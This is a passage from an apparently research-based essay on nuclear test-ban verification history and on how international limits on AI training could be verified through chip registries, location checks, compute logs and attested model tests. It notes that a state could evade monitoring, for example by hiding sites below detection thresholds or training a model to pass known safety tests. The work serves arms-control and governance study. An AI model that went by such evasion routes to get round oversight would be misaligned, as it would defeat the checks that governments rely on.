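The magnitude an explosion produces also depends on the local geology. For explosions in Nevada, seismologists found *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, so 150 kilotons there produces a magnitude of only 5.68. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would estimate more than 450 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviets had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

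American analysts corrected for geology but disagreed about how much to correct. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The administration also replaced the 1970s requirement for "adequate" verification with a stricter one for "effective" verification, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. Van der Vink and Paine argue in *The politics of verification* (1993) that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw of seismology. In their view, the main obstacle was that several administrations didn't want further limits on testing.

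### Three inspections or seven

The argument over inspections had followed a similar course two decades earlier. In February 1960 the United States proposed visiting 30 percent of unidentified events, which it expected to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets offered three. In 1962 they withdrew the offer and said each side's own instruments were enough, but they renewed it after the Cuban missile crisis.

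Meanwhile, American researchers had found fewer Soviet earthquakes than they expected, and they cut their estimate of shallow ones above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven. Khrushchev was still offering two or three. The two sides were also discussing sealed, automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three.

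An invented example shows the effect of allowing seven inspections a year instead of three. Suppose 12 Soviet events in a year remain unexplained, in line with American estimates at the time. One of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which sites to visit at random. Three visits have a 25 percent chance of including the test, and seven have a 58 percent chance. If three of the 12 events are tests, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 62 percent with three inspections and 95 percent with seven. Inspectors at the right site would still have to find evidence of the test.

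So seven inspections were better than three, but no seismologist could say whether a 25 percent chance of discovery was enough, because that depends on how much a secret test would help the cheater, how much the cheater has to lose and how much access the other country will tolerate. Daley notes that each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

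The Soviets wanted to keep the number of inspections low. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Moscow regarded inspection of military activities without disarmament as equivalent to espionage. Kennedy, for his part, needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban probably would not have had enough support in Congress even if the Soviets had accepted a number the Americans proposed.

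In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) found that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want a treaty and think workable checks won't cost too much. Talks fail partly because each side designs its checks as if dealing with an enemy, which increases the pressure to cheat or spy. They also fail because people who don't want a treaty use the real difficulties of verification to block it.

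Gallagher writes in UNIDIR's *CTBT* (2006), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute, that one of Eisenhower's advisers compared the skeptics to a child who asks for a drink of water and then for the bathroom to avoid going to bed.

Her account explains why better seismology did not settle the argument, but it is a little unfair to the honest skeptics of 1963. They had data from few explosions, and the New Mexico test had just produced a depth estimate that was off by about 130 kilometers. People learned only later that the monitoring was better than the experts had told Congress.

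### Banning what outsiders could watch

The PTBT avoided the problem of checking for underground tests by not banning them. It has no inspectors and no monitoring agency, and its five short articles don't mention verification. The governments assumed that national technical means would be enough.

It was reasonable to assume that the United States could detect tests in the atmosphere, because its monitoring system already collected debris and recorded pressure waves from Soviet tests. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a report to President Eisenhower's National Security Council, the system could almost certainly detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more but couldn't identify it as nuclear.

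Even so, the treaty didn't exactly match what instruments could detect. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space or in inland waters would be hard to detect, but the negotiators banned them anyway. Governments apparently accepted some doubt about detecting tests in space, which are expensive and difficult to carry out, but not about detecting tests underground. The United States launched its first two satellites for detecting nuclear explosions a week after the treaty took effect.

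American military leaders supported the PTBT on the condition that the government improve its monitoring and continue testing underground. The underground tests helped seismologists by giving them hundreds of explosions to study. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built Penney's network. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network would have done about ten times better.

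### The Group of Scientific Experts

Some of the technical work continued without a treaty to apply it to. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. Their task was limited to designing a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and finding out whether it worked, so they did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea.

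The group ran three large trials. In the first, held in 1984, stations sent short lists of measurements over the network that weather services use to share data. The Reagan administration had by then abandoned the goal of a comprehensive ban, and Gallagher credits the group with keeping the issue alive. In the second trial, in 1991, stations also exchanged full recordings. The third began in 1995, during the CTBT negotiations, with many stations sending data continuously. It provided the starting point for the treaty's monitoring system.

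In the late 1970s, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in principle on regional monitoring stations and on inspections at another party's request. In the mid-1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev let an American nongovernmental organization put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. When negotiators took up the CTBT in 1994, they could choose among methods that scientists had already jointly tried.

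### The International Monitoring System

The CTBT names the locations of all 337 IMS facilities, which are 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the network's status at the end of 2025.

| Type | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Waves in the ground; they send data continuously | 50 | 45 |
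| Auxiliary seismic stations | Waves in the ground; they send data on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Pressure waves in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles in the air; 40 will also measure gases such as xenon | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactive material in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

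The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyzes them and issues lists of events. Every state that has signed the treaty gets the same raw and processed data. This matters most to countries without satellites or seismic networks of their own, which would otherwise have to trust what the big powers tell them. The CTBTO reports what the instruments recorded and leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

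The organization has more than 300 staff from about 93 countries and a 2026 budget of $139.31 million, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*. Member states provide most of the money. They froze the budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, although much of the equipment is old. Engineers have kept major equipment running beyond its planned life, but the secretariat warns that this can't continue indefinitely. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support during 2025.

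Countries can support the monitoring without joining the treaty. China hasn't ratified the CTBT, but the CTBTO certified another infrasound station there in 2025. In 2001, President George W. Bush decided that the United States would pay for the monitoring network but not for preparing inspections, because he didn't intend to seek ratification.

### On-site inspections

The drafters of the CTBT also had to decide who could order an inspection, which the experts of 1958 had left open. Under the treaty, any member may request one, using IMS data or its own intelligence. The member doesn't have to reveal its sources, and some delegations considered this "a license to spy" for the United States. The treaty encourages the member to ask the suspected state for an explanation first.

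An Executive Council of 51 members must then decide within 96 hours whether to approve the inspection, which requires at least 30 votes. No country has a veto, but suspicious data doesn't automatically lead to an inspection either. Near the end of the negotiations, China had the requirement raised from a simple majority of 26. A country whose request fails may have to pay for the preparations and can lose the right to make further requests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). These penalties discourage frivolous accusations, though they could also make a small country hesitate to make a justified one.

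Up to 40 inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They need to hurry because some of the best evidence soon disappears. For example, half of any xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a nuclear explosion, decays in a little over five days. The team may search up to 1,000 square kilometers, starting with visual checks, radiation measurements and seismometers to detect small aftershocks. If the inspection continues, the inspectors can use ground-penetrating radar and, with the council's approval, drill for radioactive rock.

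Nobody has carried out such an inspection, because the rules apply only once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO holds practice inspections instead, and it chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

### What the network has caught and what it can miss

The International Monitoring System (IMS) detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The first, in October 2006, was the hardest to detect because its yield was below a kiloton and many stations didn't exist yet. Even so, more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, at a magnitude of about 4.1. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada measured xenon that matched a release from the test site. The sixth test, in 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1.

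The radioactive evidence has been less reliable. The IMS found none after North Korea's second test in 2009, even though the explosion was larger than the first. In 2013 a Japanese station did not detect xenon until 55 days after the third test. North Korea announced its tests, so the gas wasn't needed to prove that they were nuclear. If a government denied testing, it would be harder to prove that an explosion was nuclear with seismic data alone.

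The network can detect tests with a yield of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). It probably does much better in some regions. Richards and Zavales give a detection limit of about magnitude 3.25 for Eurasia and North America, which corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 25 tons by the Semipalatinsk formula. A one-kiloton explosion muffled by a factor of 70 would have a magnitude of 3.07, just below that limit. Showing what caused a tremor that small is much harder than detecting it.

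Below that level, monitoring data may not be enough to identify a nuclear test, as the American accusation against China shows. The IMS recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart on June 22, 2020, but the CTBTO (2026) said it could not determine their cause with confidence from those data alone. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and another said China had muffled the explosion.

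The independent evidence doesn't settle whether the 2020 event was a nuclear test. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from Japan's JIIA, reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated 3 to 15 tons, and that the recorded locations are more than 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a search of several earthquake databases found no event at the site that day. By the Semipalatinsk formula, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about 5 tons, or to almost 400 tons if someone had muffled the explosion by a factor of 70. The event could also have been a small earthquake. An inspection in 2020 might have determined the cause, but the treaty wasn't in force.

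*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failures by the International Monitoring System (IMS). This is a good record, but it would not include failures that nobody has discovered.

An explosion equivalent to a few pounds of TNT hardly shakes the ground outside the test site, so more seismometers won't catch the smallest violations of the zero-yield ban. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association favors letting rivals watch one another's experiments from close by. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments to confirm that no chain reaction takes place. The three governments could do this before the treaty enters into force.

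## How limits on AI training could be checked

Satellites can photograph a data center, but they can't show what its chips are computing. A limit on AI training would therefore need much more cooperation between rivals than the PTBT did. Daley works out how much by considering a simple agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let each other monitor those runs. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was about to build.

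Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's law. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the GPT-4 example, would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would reach it in 29 days, and a hundred thousand in about three.

The two governments are a long way from such an agreement. In September they discussed a smaller step, a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the US Treasury Secretary did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

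*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart (2024), divides the checking into three tasks. Inspectors have to find out where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using the known chips for a large training run, and whether a model's reported test results are authentic.

### Finding the chips

New chips are much easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. A registry could give every AI chip an identity number at the factory and record each owner until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates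 20 methods of control by how close they are to use and classes registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research.

A registry started today would miss the chips that companies already own. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A million chips would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so they can't all be hidden in one place. But the compute example above needs only ten thousand chips.

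Satellites can find most data centers of about that size. One automated search of satellite images found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It found none of the smaller sites. Electricity records have a similar limit, because many ordinary businesses also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide a site, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

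Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than the buildings that house them, because the buildings are hard to find. Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, compares these visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and says they could begin almost immediately. Inspectors would need only permission to enter, since the visits require no new technology.

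Chips can also help prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the location down to a region. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough for the whole world and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

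Nvidia already sells chips that work with such a system. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool for verifying their chips' identity and location (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch AI's total. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversions (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

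These measures are aimed at smugglers. A government that owns the chips and can take them apart is a much stronger opponent, and MIRI warns that current chip security can't be relied on against such a government.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips' time was used. A data center with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can prove how it used just over half of them, too few remain for a secret training run of 7 million chip-hours.

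Chip-hours must be accounted for much more precisely across a whole country. Five million chips provide 3.6 billion chip-hours in 30 days, and 7 million is about 0.2 percent of that. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would raise the tolerable accounting gap to 2 percent. In practice, a cheater would also have to combine the missing hours into one run, which is easier if the chips are in the same place.

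Operators could keep logs of what their chips do, and inspectors could check the logs by repeating some of the work. If an operator has falsified 1 percent of the entries and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent at about 300 checks, however large the data center is. If only 0.2 percent of the entries are false, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to reach the same 5 percent.

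Inspectors need the code, the data and the model to repeat the work, but these are the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests a way to repeat the work without revealing them to inspectors. As the chips work, the operator records cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from the data. A string reveals nothing useful about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different string. When inspectors choose a string to check, the operator sends the original data to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, repeat the work and report only whether it complied with the rules.

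Nobody has built such a center. One technical problem is that a computer can get slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, so the checkers need a way to distinguish harmless variation from a false log.

The two countries must also trust whatever device produces the strings. Some AI chips can already produce them using "confidential computing," a set of security features that protect data during processing and provide evidence of what code a chip is running. But nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China might suspect a hidden function in an American design, and the United States might suspect one in a Chinese design. The Oxford team's other option is to put simpler devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes this further with a method for recording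 everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to analyze this raw evidence to determine how the cluster was used.

Less intrusive methods give weaker evidence. Software that analyzes power use, network traffic and similar measurements has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But Ansari notes that researchers haven't systematically tested this software against operators who try to fool it, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for methods based on power alone. Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that each group can be used to answer users' questions but can't easily be combined with the others for a large training run. Ansari is more doubtful, because developers are getting better at training over slow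 connections.

People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, recommends whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work alongside three technical approaches: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. It describes these as six largely independent layers. A cheater would have to defeat all of them, and a frontier training run involves many people who might reveal the violation. How well the human layers work would depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are, which may differ a good deal between countries.

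### Making sure that test results are authentic

An agreement could also require each country to report how its new models perform on safety tests. Other countries would want to know that the developer tested the real model and not a weaker one. They might also want to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train the model to pass.

Confidential computing could also help. The model and the test would run in a protected part of the chip, using only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's material. The chip would then issue a signed statement identifying the model, a process called attestation. Inspectors could use this statement to check whether the tested model is the one the developer trained or now offers to customers.

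Limited versions of the technology exist, but Ansari reports that the systems for AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several chips, and large models need many. An authentic result can also come from a poor test, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A more speculative idea is to let an AI system that both countries trust examine the secret material and report only its verdict. But the countries would need a way to trust the inspecting AI, which is much the same problem they have with the AI under inspection.

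### What is ready and what would take years

| Method | What it would help to establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with cameras | Where declared chips are | Usable now, with access |
| Satellite and electricity data | Whether there are large undeclared sites | Usable now; weak for small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Usable now; effectiveness unclear |
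| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | In commercial use; not secure enough against a state |
| Classifying work from power and network data | Whether chips are training a model | Works with honest operators; unproven against cheats |
| Tamper-evident records of network traffic | What a cluster has done | Needs development |
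| Repeating logged work in a neutral data center | Whether the logs are true | Needs development |
| Secure meters on chips | How much computing took place | Needs development |
| Attested tests of models | Whether results are authentic | Limited versions exist; needs development |
| Cryptographic approval of each run by several governments | Whether all parties have agreed to it | Speculative |

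In an early study from 2023, Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of checking chips could be reduced to a level that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. This would first require developing affordable inspection methods that protect secrets and setting up a modest system that governments could quickly expand. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Rough calculations also suggested that chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear nonproliferation inspections, or less.

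Later studies estimate how long the preparations would take. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into new chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

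These reports are optimistic only under certain conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that governments make a serious effort, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature, while the concentration of chipmaking that would make them practical may not last. AI may now shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips and data centers would have to replace the old ones.

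If Washington and Beijing signed the reference agreement next month, they would at first have to check compliance through visits, cameras, satellites and informants. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But a government would have to want the agreement very much to let a rival's inspectors into its best data centers.

### How far chips resemble bomb material

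Ansari compares a chip registry to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. An inspector can count chips in a rack much as an IAEA inspector weighs plutonium.

A chip's importance depends on how someone uses it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors who doubt last month's figure can weigh the material again. Inspectors of AI training can't remeasure last month's computing, so if nobody made a reliable record at the time, the evidence may be gone. This is why so many of the proposals involve logs and commitments.

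AI chips also become outdated much faster than plutonium decays. Developers replace them after several years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock of it stays dangerous indefinitely. If every new chip were registered, hidden old chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. They would therefore matter less the longer an agreement lasted, unless better algorithms made them useful again.

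The largest difference from nuclear material is that a finished model can be copied. Inspectors who find missing plutonium can lock it up again, but seizing the chips that trained a model doesn't get the copies back. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the original. If a training run takes three days on a hundred thousand chips, a monthly inspection would usually come too late, and someone has to be able to respond to an alarm within days or hours. Scher and Thiergart would also keep the most powerful models in a few closely watched data centers, with security strong enough to stop anyone from taking the weights, the numbers that make up a model.

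Baker found that the IAEA's older nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Outsiders discovered the other secret programs, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced weapons. With AI there might be less time to recover from missing a secret program, so the search for undeclared chips should start as soon as the agreement takes effect.

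### Transparency against security

A country that opens its data centers to prove it is complying also shows a rival how they work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this trade-off as one reason arms control is so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, each side needs enough transparency to judge whether the other is complying, but that transparency can expose weaknesses the other side could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

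Limits are hardest to check where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets. A large AI data center is as visible as a missile field, but its chips may serve shoppers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Records of how the chips are used could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

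Such fears have disrupted inspections before. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried they would learn about his security forces. In AI, China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether the company's location checks could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*).

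Governments have nonetheless disclosed a good deal of sensitive information. Baker points out that nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection does not harm security when spies and satellites have already revealed everything an inspector might see by accident.

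### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can worsen this trade-off, because software that extracts more evidence of compliance from the same data also extracts more secrets.

Better monitoring technology can prevent a deal if it makes the inspected country allow less access. On an invented scale of access from 0 to 10, suppose the monitoring country needs at least 4 to feel confident and the inspected country will allow at most 6, so they can agree on anything from 4 to 6. Better analysis software then lowers the monitors' minimum to 3, but the inspected country realizes how much a rival could learn and will allow only 2, so no agreement is possible. If the inspected country's limit had fallen only to 5.5, the range for agreement would have grown from 2 points to 2.5.

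Daley expects fear of spying and demands for stricter checks to reinforce each other. A country that fears spying restricts its data, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, as opponents of a test ban did by citing explosions in underground cavities. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. The inspected country also has to worry about what better AI might later extract from records its rival has kept.

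This argument is hypothetical, and the history of arms control offers some evidence against it. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. But those inspectors examined missiles and trucks, which reveal less about a country's economy than its computing records would.

Daley offers three remedies, which are meant to slow the cycle down and not to end it:

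- **Filterability.** The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected country check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.
- **Testing the doubts.** Experts should try to defeat the system under conditions agreed in advance, disclose who pays them, have others repeat the work and report how uncertain the results are. A panel that both sides trust could handle the sensitive parts in private. Critics would then have to point to tested weaknesses.
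- **Joint trials before negotiations.** Seismologists from rival countries did this for the CTBT, but they took two decades. Daley wants short cycles of tests, starting unofficially if necessary, with chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers taking part.

Some unofficial work has begun without a treaty, as it did among the seismologists. In November 2026, researchers from China, the United States and Britain published a joint paper on what the US and China could verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries can trust. The paper is still a long way from a joint trial.

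### Who does the inspecting

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines how common such arrangements are, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

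In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and international institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, international institutions supplied them in 47.4 percent of cases. These figures describe the arrangements governments chose and do not measure how well they worked. The two-country treaties also involve only a few pairs of countries.

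Judging by this record, American and Chinese inspectors would check each other under the reference agreement. Daley instead proposes a technical secretariat that both governments run, which would be unusual for a treaty between two countries. One reason to consider it is that an AI agreement would need continuous monitoring more than occasional visits, and in the same data, institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other did.

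The two-country treaties also contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that ban concealment. These clauses are worth copying in an AI agreement, which could forbid its members to hide data centers from each other's satellites. Hiding a data center would then be a violation, whatever its chips were used for.

Inspectors will be hard to hire, whoever employs them, because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

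## What the United Nations did for nuclear arms control

Talks on an AI agreement could begin between the United States and China, or at the UN, where every member state has a seat. Governments tried both approaches with nuclear weapons, starting at the UN less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

On January 24, 1946, the General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had proposed the commission in Moscow the month before. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Their job was to recommend ways of sharing scientific information, keeping atomic energy peaceful, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting countries that obeyed the rules from those that didn't.

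Bernard Baruch, who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, presented the American proposal on June 14. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. It would control the world's uranium and run the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under license. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the field to recognize misuse.

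This arrangement would have made inspection easier. If only the Authority may run a certain kind of plant, inspectors who find someone else running one don't have to work out what it is for. The proposal to let only an international laboratory train the largest AI models has the same advantage.

The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He said a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too little time for a long debate.

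Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. The Soviet plan was weak on inspection, and one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any control. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. But he wanted the inspectors to work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

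On December 30, the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where it had no chance because the Soviet Union could veto it. Debate continued into 1948 without result.

Baruch had added the veto clause and the threat of sanctions to a milder plan from a State Department committee. Some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" from the start, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. It gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object, and it's doubtful that it would have achieved much. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others could hardly have punished it without risking a war, whatever the voting rules.

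The two sides also disagreed about who should give something up first, which was harder to fix by redrafting. The United States regarded its atomic bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe and wouldn't surrender them without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

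Even a better plan would probably have failed. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either. A diplomat's recollection after so long is weak evidence by itself, but the timing of the Soviet program supports it. The UN gave the two governments a place to present their plans, but it couldn't make either government want the other's plan.

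### Pressure from countries without the bomb

On April 2, 1954, a month after Castle Bravo, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Nehru thought governments could stop testing at once while they continued to argue about disarmament. India took the proposal to the UN Disarmament Commission in July, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the test-ban talks by a campaigner who followed them in Geneva. Eisenhower's National Security Council dismissed the idea as "not practical."

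Formal talks began in 1955, in a subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. India had raised the subject but had no seat. In 1957 the General Assembly made nuclear testing a separate item on its agenda.

In late 1962, at the UN General Assembly, 37 countries without nuclear weapons demanded an end to atmospheric testing by January 1, 1963. They wanted either a full ban or a limited one together with a temporary halt to underground tests. Britain and the United States sponsored a rival resolution calling for a full ban with international verification or, failing that, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Nine months later, the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in those three environments. The nuclear powers chose the version that suited them, but the Assembly had made them state their positions in public.

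In December 1955 the Assembly also set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to study fallout, with scientists from 15 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Japan. The US government supported the committee partly because it hoped a careful study would reduce the pressure for a test ban.

UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, concluded that even the smallest doses of radiation could cause genetic damage, and that ending contamination from nuclear tests would benefit human health. Soviet members wanted the report to demand an immediate halt to testing, but the majority voted against this and left the decision to governments. The committee's restraint made its findings harder to dismiss as propaganda. When the US Atomic Energy Commission played down the danger, critics could cite a report that American scientists had helped to write.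 The UN's new scientific panel on AI may be useful for the same reason.

### How the IAEA began

In a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and other nuclear material, and the agency would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower hoped this would also reduce the amount left for bombs.

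The UN did little of the early drafting of the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States began the work with a small group of Western countries, several of which mined uranium, and brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil in 1956. A conference of 81 countries then met at UN headquarters and unanimously approved the statute that October. The IAEA began work the following year. It is independent of the UN but reports to the General Assembly every year.

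The agency is much more modest than the one Baruch wanted. It inspects countries' nuclear plants instead of owning them, and it has no power to abolish weapons. The Soviet Union, which had rejected the Baruch Plan, could accept the agency because it didn't have to submit its own weapons program to inspection. The planned stock of donated nuclear material stayed small, so the agency became known for inspections and technical help.

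### A committee with neutral members

The talks on testing passed through a series of committees, most of them in Geneva.

| Forum | Years | Members | Work on nuclear testing |
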